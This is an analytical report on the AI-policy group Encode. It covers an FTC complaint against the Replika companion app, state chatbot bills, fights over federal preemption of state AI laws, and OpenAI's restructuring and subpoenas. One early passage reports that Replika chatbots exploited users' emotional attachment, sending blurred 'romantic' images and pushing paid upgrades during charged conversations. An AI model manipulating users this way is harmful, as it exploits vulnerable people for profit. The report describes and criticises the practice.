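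The first part of the complaint concerned Replika's advertising. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised emotional and therapeutic benefits that no clinical study had confirmed, and made unsupported claims about Replika as a language teacher and financial coach. The groups also accused Luka of misstating research and inventing testimonials, some using real people's social media handles to look authentic. Several ads were aimed at teenagers, though Replika was officially for adults.

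The second part concerned the app's design. The groups argued that Luka made its chatbots as humanlike as possible, which misled users into becoming dependent on them, and then exploited the attachment to sell subscriptions. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, described an example from the complaint in which a chatbot sends the user a blurred "romantic" image, and clicking on it brings up an offer of the paid version. Chatbots also suggested upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

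The advertising claims are easier to prove, because a testimonial from a customer who does not exist is false whatever one thinks of AI companions. The argument about design is harder to prove, because a user may know that Replika is software and still want a humanlike companion. Chow cited research supporting both sides. One study found that users formed attachments in as little as two weeks, while others found that such apps could help people as well as make them dependent. The timing of the sales offers is probably the best evidence of unfairness, since it suggests that Luka took advantage of users' attachment.

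Luka did not answer TIME's requests for comment, and the FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against the company. Ferguson, who had just become chairman, had given reason to expect the FTC's inaction a few months earlier, when he wrote that regulators should not create "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses." This is a serious objection to the design argument, though not to the argument about fake testimonials.

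Ferguson's FTC did take up companion chatbots that September, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit their chatbots. The seven included Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, but not Luka, and the orders were part of a study, not an enforcement action, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). Encode and its partners may have helped draw the agency's attention to the subject, but Setzer's death had already brought it much wider attention.

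Italy's data protection authority did fine Luka €5 million for violations that included processing people's data without a proper legal basis and not informing them adequately (EDPB's *AI*). That case was separate from the American complaint and did not concern dependence or false advertising.

### State chatbot bills and free speech

State legislators have been more active than the FTC. By August 2026 they had introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank.

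In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed a chatbot safety bill for young users. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *Youth Online Safety*, its sponsors were Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act. In California, after Governor Newsom vetoed a child safety bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced a joint measure in January 2026. LAist reported criticism that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out advocates who had been working with legislators.

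Encode does not appear to have led any of these campaigns. It may have supported some of the bills, since Revanur told Qureshi that partners ask it to back legislation on children's safety. But its August 2026 list of achievements does not mention a chatbot law. The list includes Encode's support for frontier laws in New York and Illinois that it did not formally sponsor, so it would probably also have included a major role in a chatbot law.

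Such bills can limit what adults and older teenagers say and read. A company that must treat children differently has to find out who is a child, and a strict bill may make it check everyone's age. An adult who wants to ask about an abusive marriage might then have to show identification. If a bill defines harm vaguely and punishes a company whenever a conversation harms a minor, the company's safest choice is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide or sex at all, even with a sixteen-year-old looking for help.

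ITIF criticized chatbot bills for relying on age verification, "nebulous definitions of 'harm'" and the idea of online addiction. It also accepted that suicides and other recent cases showed a clear need for effective rules, so its dispute with child safety groups is mainly about what those rules should be.

The deepfake measures raise free-speech concerns too, though not equally. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform has only 48 hours to act and risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up, so it has an incentive to delete reported images that are lawful. The DEFIANCE Act would leave the decision to a court, which would hear from both sides first. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes online censorship, supports the bill in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, partly because the bill is so specific.

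Revanur told Qureshi that Encode considers free speech every time a partner asks it to support a child safety bill. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, reads the text closely and makes sure his colleagues consider how the bill would limit free speech, which she said Encode values as much as child safety. She also said Encode has "bright lines" around what it will support, but did not say what they are or name a bill it had turned down. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Calvin's review changes the decision.

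*AI 2030* firmly demands that governments protect free speech and anonymity, which suggests where one of those lines should be. A bill that made every chatbot user show identification would be hard to reconcile with that demand. Encode's approach to Replika's advertising largely avoids the problem, because the FTC can act against a fake testimonial without knowing any user's age.

### What became of courts, policing, hiring and surveillance?

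The table compares Encode's subjects in three years, but the evidence is uneven. For 2021 it is mostly The Christian Science Monitor's account of what members were doing, for 2024 *AI 2030* and a selection of press releases, and for 2026 the eight "recent wins" on Encode's website.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, policing and surveillance | Facial recognition; local surveillance rules; a state privacy bill | Audits, redress and control over personal data in *AI 2030* | None |
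| Hiring and work | A stated concern, but no major campaign | Workers' rights and retraining in *AI 2030* | None |
| Children and teenagers | Software that watches students during tests or tries to predict violence | Sexual deepfakes; Setzer's death | The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also protects adults |
| Frontier models and OpenAI | None | SB 1047; the brief against OpenAI's restructuring | Three state laws; OpenAI's restructuring |
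| Military AI | None | Human control of nuclear weapons | The nuclear policy; research on reliable AI for defense |
| Federal limits on state laws | None | None | Defeat of the ten-year moratorium |

Encode added child safety to its work on algorithmic justice in 2024 and had largely dropped algorithmic justice by 2026. *AI 2030*, published in the spring of 2024, still asked governments to protect young people's rights at work, in school and in the criminal justice system. But it was a list of proposals, and Encode's staff campaigned on other issues.

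Child safety therefore replaced algorithmic justice as Encode's main work on present harms, but judging by the 2026 list of achievements, it did not take up most of the organization's time. Only one of the eight achievements concerns a harm that children already suffer, while four concern frontier laws or OpenAI. If something crowded out the work on courts and policing, it was more likely frontier safety than deepfakes.

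Encode returned to surveillance in early 2025, when it warned in an article that China was using international technical standards to spread facial recognition and cameras in street lights. It called for the United States to invest more in setting standards. Encode mentioned the ACLU's warnings about street light surveillance, but it was mainly concerned with competition with China. In 2021 the students had wanted to stop American governments from using facial recognition.

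Revanur's stated priorities have changed in the same way. She told Qureshi that Encode was looking for political candidates who would address catastrophic risk and had ambitious plans for "near-term issues like job loss and kid safety." Her examples did not include bias in courts and hiring.

She did not explain why Encode dropped the older subjects, but politics is a plausible reason. Almost nobody defends sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, and a bill against them can pass the Senate unanimously. Bail algorithms divided even the reformers in 2020, and employers defend hiring software. A staff of ten that wants laws to pass has good reason to choose deepfakes. But that choice does not help a defendant with a biased score, who has no equivalent of the 48-hour deadline.

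Encode may have helped such a defendant indirectly by fighting the ten-year moratorium in Congress, which threatened state AI laws in general, including laws on bail scores and hiring software. Its opposition helped protect algorithmic justice laws that other groups were still trying to pass.

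## How did the fight over federal limits on state AI laws widen its alliances?

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause applied to any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence or automated decision systems," as quoted in a letter to Congress from a group called NAIA.

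That wording threatened both of the movements Encode works with. A frontier law regulates AI models, California's 2019 act requiring bias reviews of bail tools regulates automated decision systems, and state bans on sexual deepfakes regulate what people do with AI. Ordinary laws against fraud or discrimination would have stayed in force because they don't single out AI, but the clause would have suspended the AI-specific laws and "replaced them with essentially nothing," as the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, later put it.

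### The ten-year moratorium

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* shows how wide the opposition was. Data & Society, whose director had urged the Senate in 2023 not to focus on doomsday scenarios, wanted states to be able to act against discrimination in government programs and landlords who set rents by algorithm. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, worried about pornographic deepfakes, and the Teamsters union worried about workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could change the world within two years and that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

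Encode itself objected to the moratorium over present harms, warning that it would expose people to "deepfake pornography" and "AI-driven fraud." It also promoted a protest letter from 260 state lawmakers, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Encode was co-sponsoring SB 53 at the time, but its statement did not mention frontier models. This was politically sensible, since many states had laws on deepfakes and none had yet enacted one on frontier models.

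On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode's partner on the deepfake bills, says it helped organize the state lawmakers, more than 130 advocacy groups and over 25,000 petitions from voters. Republicans had written the clause, and few of them would have voted to remove it unless it was already lost, so the margin is a poor measure of what this organizing achieved. If the coalition made a difference, it did so in the weeks before the vote, and objections from Republican state lawmakers probably mattered more than the petitions.

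### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders were trying again by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they used the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) announced the same day that the coalition was already fighting back, and accused AI companies of "killing people, discriminating against vulnerable communities, and jacking up energy bills." More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions also sent letters. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

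President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but it can make them expensive to keep. Six months later, states were still "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

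Some of the state laws the administration targeted addressed present harms. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), the administration proposed action against state AI laws in July 2026 and singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Colorado had already repealed the ban. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

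### The third round

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In late May, Revanur told Qureshi that Encode was in its "third preemption rodeo." Revanur said the other side was too divided to offer any framework that would "get anyone to peel" away from the coalition.

About a week later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more serious offer, a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, licensed independent bodies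 would have checked the largest developers twice a year, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Both terms were stricter than those in Illinois.

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said preempting the states would be a "generational mistake." His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week to pressure Trahan. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous," while the industry group NetChoice objected to its "aggressive auditing regime."

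Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, within three months of Revanur's remark. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the new bill because it left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to *ICYMI* from Trahan's office.

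Encode also saw the bill as an improvement. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the draft and "a step in the right direction," though he said important issues remained. Encode's closest ally, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more critical. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal audit market would take years to set up. Carson also feared that courts might read the override clause broadly enough to reach laws protecting patients and consumers, and he objected that the override, unlike the June draft's, had no end date.

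On November 19, Trahan announced that the bill would switch to "floor preemption," under which stricter state laws survive. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force under a floor, but a ceiling would override it. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

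By early December 2026, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control the House, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law must also survive a possible veto from a president who wants light regulation.

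### How the coalition works

Revanur's colleague Adam, presumably the policy vice president Adam Billen, runs monthly calls to coordinate what she described as hundreds of allies. She listed "family-first conservatives," mothers who had lost children to AI companions, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who wanted to protect their voices and likenesses from cloning. Encode used to ask student volunteers to call their members of Congress, but Revanur said this rarely produced the results Encode wanted, and that she could not honestly claim to speak for the public. Encode now brings together groups that already have a position and lets them make their own case.

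She says the calls also build trust. An ally who dislikes a line in a bill can phone Encode about it before objecting in public, and after a year of working together will often accept the explanation. This helps Encode's small staff, which reads bills closely, because many of its allies have no specialist in AI law.

It is hard to say how much of this was Encode's doing. The letters and public statements show that the opposition was broad, but not who recruited whom. Revanur credited Americans for Responsible Innovation alongside Encode. The Teamsters and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also opposed the moratorium, had their own reasons to defend state laws and might have done so without a monthly call. Encode probably contributed most by helping such groups act at the same time, which matters when a clause can appear in a large bill with only weeks to go.

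The coalition's opponents had far more money. Qureshi said Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Revanur said such groups were increasingly a "paper tiger." She argued that money buys influence when voters aren't paying attention, as it did with cryptocurrency, but that the public already wanted AI regulated. She added that some candidates had gained donations and name recognition from the attacks.

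The spending may still have worked despite a few such candidates, because a super PAC can also frighten legislators it never targets, and the bills they decide not to introduce are hard to count. But Revanur's argument does help explain why Encode put its effort into allies. A group with ten employees can't match $125 million, but a bereaved parent or a Republican legislator can reach people whom advertising may not persuade.

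### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is weak evidence because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast noted that it depends on the group's own assumptions.

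A better argument is that a developer trains one frontier model and offers it in every state, so a California rule on testing that model affects people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, people in states without a frontier law need protection just as much. The federal government is also better placed to protect the sensitive information in safety reports, as Revanur conceded to Qureshi.

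The coalition replies that Congress has repeatedly offered to remove state laws before putting anything adequate in their place. States can also improve on one another's laws, as Illinois did by adding audits, and a federal ceiling would stop that. Revanur argued that the state laws give advocates leverage, because Congress now has to offer something stronger. The June draft supports her argument, because it kept much of the state laws' scope and definition of catastrophic risk and added stricter audits and penalties.

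A federal floor would address most of this. It would protect people in states that haven't acted and let New York keep its shorter deadline. But companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is what industry wants to avoid. For frontier developers the extra burden would be modest, because the three state laws already share most of their definitions. The patchwork is a bigger problem for a small company selling hiring software in twenty states, and the FRONTIER Act would do little to help that company.

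The argument for a national rule is much weaker for bail scores, the issue Encode started with, than for frontier safety, its newer cause. A county court uses the scores on local defendants, and California can require a bias review without changing anything in Ohio.

### The bargain that could divide the coalition

Revanur told Qureshi that it is easier to rally people with different goals "against a common enemy" than to get them to support the same thing. Everyone who opposed the moratorium wanted the same vote from the Senate, so a fair housing group worried about rents and a safety researcher worried about bioweapons didn't have to share each other's concerns. Similarly, civil rights groups and bail companies had both urged a "no" vote on Proposition 25 for incompatible reasons. A replacement law has to protect some things and give up others, so the coalition's members would have to decide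 whose laws matter most.

Suppose Congress required twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, as the June draft did, and in exchange overrode state laws on algorithmic discrimination. General civil rights laws would stay in force.

| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| People in states without a frontier law | Audits of models that could affect them | Their state's power to pass an AI discrimination law |
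| Californians | Audits that SB 53 does not require | Bias reviews of bail tools |
| Job applicants in a state with AI hiring rules | The same audits | Any right under those rules to notice or to a check for bias |
| Frontier developers | Freedom from state discrimination rules on their models | The cost of stricter audits |
| Makers of hiring software | Freedom from state discrimination rules | Little or nothing |
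| Frontier safety groups | A national law stronger than any state's | The trust of civil rights allies |

A rejected job applicant could still sue for discrimination, but she might never learn that software had ranked her or get the records to show that it was biased. Rules requiring notice and testing exist to solve that problem. The makers of hiring software would benefit most, because they are too small to face the frontier audits and would no longer have to follow the state rules.

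Neither of Obernolte and Trahan's bills proposed this trade. Both would mainly have replaced the states' frontier laws, and the FRONTIER Act was narrower still. But the June draft might have overridden some discrimination laws, because a rule that makes a developer test a model for bias before selling it arguably concerns development, while one that makes an employer check its hiring software concerns use. The administration's complaint about Colorado's law also suggests that a president might ask for discrimination laws to be overridden in return for signing a frontier bill.

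Encode has not ruled out preemption. Revanur said opponents would not "come to the table" for less than "something stronger than what already exists." She also wanted a federal law to give enough resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. Calvin praised the FRONTIER Act when it would still have overridden state rules. These positions concern frontier safety, and neither Revanur nor Calvin said whether Encode would reject a strong frontier law that also overrode state discrimination laws.

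## How did it intervene in OpenAI's restructuring, and what did that cost it?

In December 2024, a few months before the fight over preemption began, Encode asked a federal court to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. OpenAI restructured anyway in October 2025, but on terms that left the nonprofit with much more power than the company had first proposed. Two months earlier, OpenAI had served subpoenas on Encode and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home.

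### How a charity came to control a business

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity." OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter that Calvin and his colleague Sunny Gandhi signed to oppose the restructuring.

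By 2019, OpenAI had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed. It created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with several rules to keep those investors from taking over:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Its directors had a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to the nonprofit's mission, and state attorneys general could enforce it.
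- Investors' profits had a cap. If the cap were ten times the investment, for example, someone who put in $1 billion could take out at most $10 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.
- The nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI.
- In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

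The directors had to put the mission first, so if they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could not release it just to save investors billions.

In late December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares and do charitable work in fields like health care and education. In the example, the new company's directors would have to weigh the danger against the investors' billions, and only shareholders could sue them over how they balanced the two.

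OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. It argued in court that its significant competitors could all offer ordinary shares to investors and employees, and that recent investors had demanded the right to withdraw funds if it did not simplify its structure. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) called its mission its "North Star" and described its restructuring as a way to pursue that mission while competing with for-profit rivals. This is a serious argument, because a nonprofit that can't afford to build frontier models has much less say over how safe they are.

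Not For Private Gain replied that investors' dislike of profit caps did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI's May letter offered a partial explanation. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a critical summary, the company conceded that the nonprofit's oversight had itself deterred investors. This concession made OpenAI's case more coherent, but it also confirmed the critics' suspicion that investors wanted a board with more freedom to favor them.

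### A brief on Musk's side

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his company xAI joined as a plaintiff. In late 2024 he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the restructuring until a trial decided whether it was legal.

Encode asked to file its amicus brief on December 27, 2024, according to the court's stamp on the document. In a press release dated two days later, Encode gave the filing date as "today," and Revanur, speaking to Qureshi, recalled it as early 2025. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode supported the part of Musk's motion that sought to block the restructuring and took no position on his other requests.

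Encode made three arguments:

1. **The public has an interest in the outcome.** Judges consider the public interest when they decide on an injunction. Encode quoted the 2023 statement on extinction, which Altman had signed. It added that people who doubted that danger should still care about safe AI because of problems like algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses.
2. **The restructuring would weaken legal duties that protect safety.** Under Delaware law, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals, while the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no duty at all. Encode asked how a company that needed to earn a return could ever keep the promise to stop competing and help a rival. It also quoted a 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety."
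3. **No price could compensate the nonprofit.** OpenAI had warned investors that money might not matter much after AGI. If so, Encode argued, no sum could make up for losing control over how AGI arrived.

The second argument was the strongest, since it relied on the wording of a statute and on OpenAI's own promises. But it overstated the difference between choosing a charity and choosing a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general later got OpenAI to write into the new company's founding document that its directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. The third argument depended on OpenAI's most ambitious predictions about AGI. If AGI is decades away or changes less than OpenAI expects, control of the company has a price like any other asset.

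Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed Encode's position in its press release. Hinton said that letting OpenAI tear up its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to others in the field. Neither man signed the brief, which Encode filed alone.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a blogger's close reading of the court record. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reported that she later refused a brief from former OpenAI employees. Timing may explain the difference, since Encode filed before she ruled on the injunction and the former employees filed afterward.

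The judge denied the injunction in March 2025. The main question was whether early emails between Musk and the other founders had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use his donations for a charitable purpose. She called this "a toss-up," which was not enough for an injunction, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought the public interest at stake justified a faster trial on that claim.

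Nothing in the ruling suggests that Encode's brief made a difference. Encode had written about the public interest, but the judge treated that as depending on whether there was a trust. If there was, she wrote, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest. Encode could not help her with the emails, which were between Musk and the people he was suing.

The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on May 18 and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). By the time of the ruling, the restructuring was more than six months old. Musk promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing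 case against OpenAI*).

### Two appeals to the attorneys general

Musk had to show that OpenAI had made a binding commitment to him. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, did not need to show this, because supervising charities is part of their job. Two coalitions asked them to act in April 2025. Both wanted the restructuring halted, but for different reasons.

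Not For Private Gain addressed its letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and three Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers on Encode's amicus brief, signed for a new group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

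Some of Encode's allies from both camps signed too, including Russell and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had both endorsed *AI 2030* the year before. Marc Rotenberg, who had criticized the focus on catastrophe in 2023, also signed, as did Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, Encode's partner in the complaint against Replika. Nonprofit control could appeal to frontier safety researchers as a check on dangerous models and to critics of corporate power as a check on investors.

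The letter's signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to put 13 questions to OpenAI, keep the nonprofit in control, and preserve the profit caps, the nonprofit's claim to AGI and the promise to help a rival. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the other coalition, later called EyesOnOpenAI. It petitioned Bonta on April 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). More than 50 organizations signed, including The California Endowment and a Teamsters council. Color of Change, which had opposed Proposition 25 with Encode, also signed, as did Economic Security California, which had co-sponsored Encode's frontier bills.

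This coalition focused mainly on money. It asked Bonta to calculate the market value of OpenAI's charitable assets, which the coalition estimated at up to $300 billion, and to have OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health care companies became for-profit businesses and the proceeds created new foundations, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, told KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition did not oppose such conversions in general.

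The two sets of demands were hard to reconcile. Blackwell's coalition wanted OpenAI to pay $300 billion to independent charities, which would have left a for-profit company in control of the technology. Encode wanted the nonprofit to keep everything, so there would have been no sale and no windfall for California. The two groups could still campaign at the same time because both needed Bonta to stop the December plan.

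### The revision of May 2025

On May 5, OpenAI gave way on one point, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, without profit caps. In a letter published that day, Altman wrote that in 2015 the founders "did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used," according to Lawfare. That is a fair reason for flaws in the original structure, but some of the promises at issue were much more recent. Altman had defended the profit caps and nonprofit control to Congress in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success.

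"Control" could also mean much less than before. A nonprofit that only chooses a company's directors can replace them after a bad decision, but it can't immediately stop the company from selling a dangerous model. Encode and its allies wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12. According to the critical summary of OpenAI's letter, they believed that five of the six safeguards they cared about would still disappear.

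### What the attorneys general accepted

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object. In return, they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Calvin signed with Whitmer and two others. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The table is based on the statement's comparison.

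| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of the company's directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's control of the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
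| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to help a rival survive? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Under the most important safety condition, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. In such decisions, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The Foundation has a right to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees.

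The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Since the Foundation has 26 percent of the shares, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote together to dismiss a director without its support. That protection will weaken if the company issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

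OpenAI's senior executives must also meet the attorneys general's staff at least every three months. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any deal that reduces the Foundation's rights and pay for experts to help the states assess the deal.

The biggest weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company, and the agreement required only one more separate director within a year. Directors who want the company to grow must also judge, for the Foundation, whether its next model is too dangerous. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could do this consistently. The committee's exact powers also depend partly on a document that OpenAI has not published.

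The financial terms could add to the conflict. The Foundation will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The value of its 26 percent stake implied that the company was worth about $500 billion, so the company would have to reach about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. That gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when it may need to stop a release.

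### Did Encode improve the outcome?

Encode lists OpenAI's restructuring among its recent wins, but the result looks more like a partial defeat when compared with its original demands. The amicus brief had asked the court to stop the restructuring, which went ahead. Of the six safeguards that the April letter asked the attorneys general to preserve, the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI are gone, and the other four survive in a weaker form. For instance, the new company must put the mission first only in safety decisions, and the promise to help a rival is not in its certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

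The December plan is a fairer comparison, since OpenAI would probably have carried it out if nobody had objected. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no veto over a dangerous model. Calvin and his co-signers seem right in calling the final arrangement "a substantial improvement" on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement Encode caused. Bonta and Jennings had the power to impose conditions and were already paying attention. Jennings filed her own brief in Musk's case, and Bonta was investigating before either coalition's April appeal. EyesOnOpenAI also claims to have been "one of the driving forces" behind the nonprofit's survival. Musk's bid for OpenAI may partly explain the power to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers after the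 bid to fend off a hostile takeover.

The Charter is the best evidence that Encode influenced the outcome. Encode had brought up the Charter's promise to help a rival in December 2024 and again in the April letter, while the charities' petition was about assets. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." The attorneys general could have found the promise themselves, since it was on OpenAI's website. But Encode and its allies had spent months explaining why it mattered, so they probably deserve some credit for the safety terms. The charities have a better claim to have influenced the Foundation's larger stake.

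The charities were less satisfied than Encode. They had wanted the money to go to independent organizations, but it went to a foundation run mostly by the company's own directors. In May 2026, they cited evidence from the Musk trial in asking Bonta to reopen the agreement and commission an independent valuation, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). A July commentary in Fortune (2026) reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, and that no independent appraiser had checked whether the nonprofit received fair value.

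### The subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and either side in a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. OpenAI sent several to its critics in 2025 as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit.

On a Tuesday evening in August, as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to their home and handed him a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also served Encode at its office. Revanur told Qureshi that it is unusual to serve an organization's general counsel personally as well. Calvin said that OpenAI used the office subpoena to ask about Encode's funders and any communications with Musk, but that it used his to seek his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees as well.

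OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published a list of nine requests. It refers to donations to "You or ENCODE," so it appears to come from the subpoena to Calvin. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, reproduced the list in full in *OpenAI #15*.

| What OpenAI asked for | Only about Musk or other named outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination on OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Yes |
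| Communications with them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Any donation or loan from Musk | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
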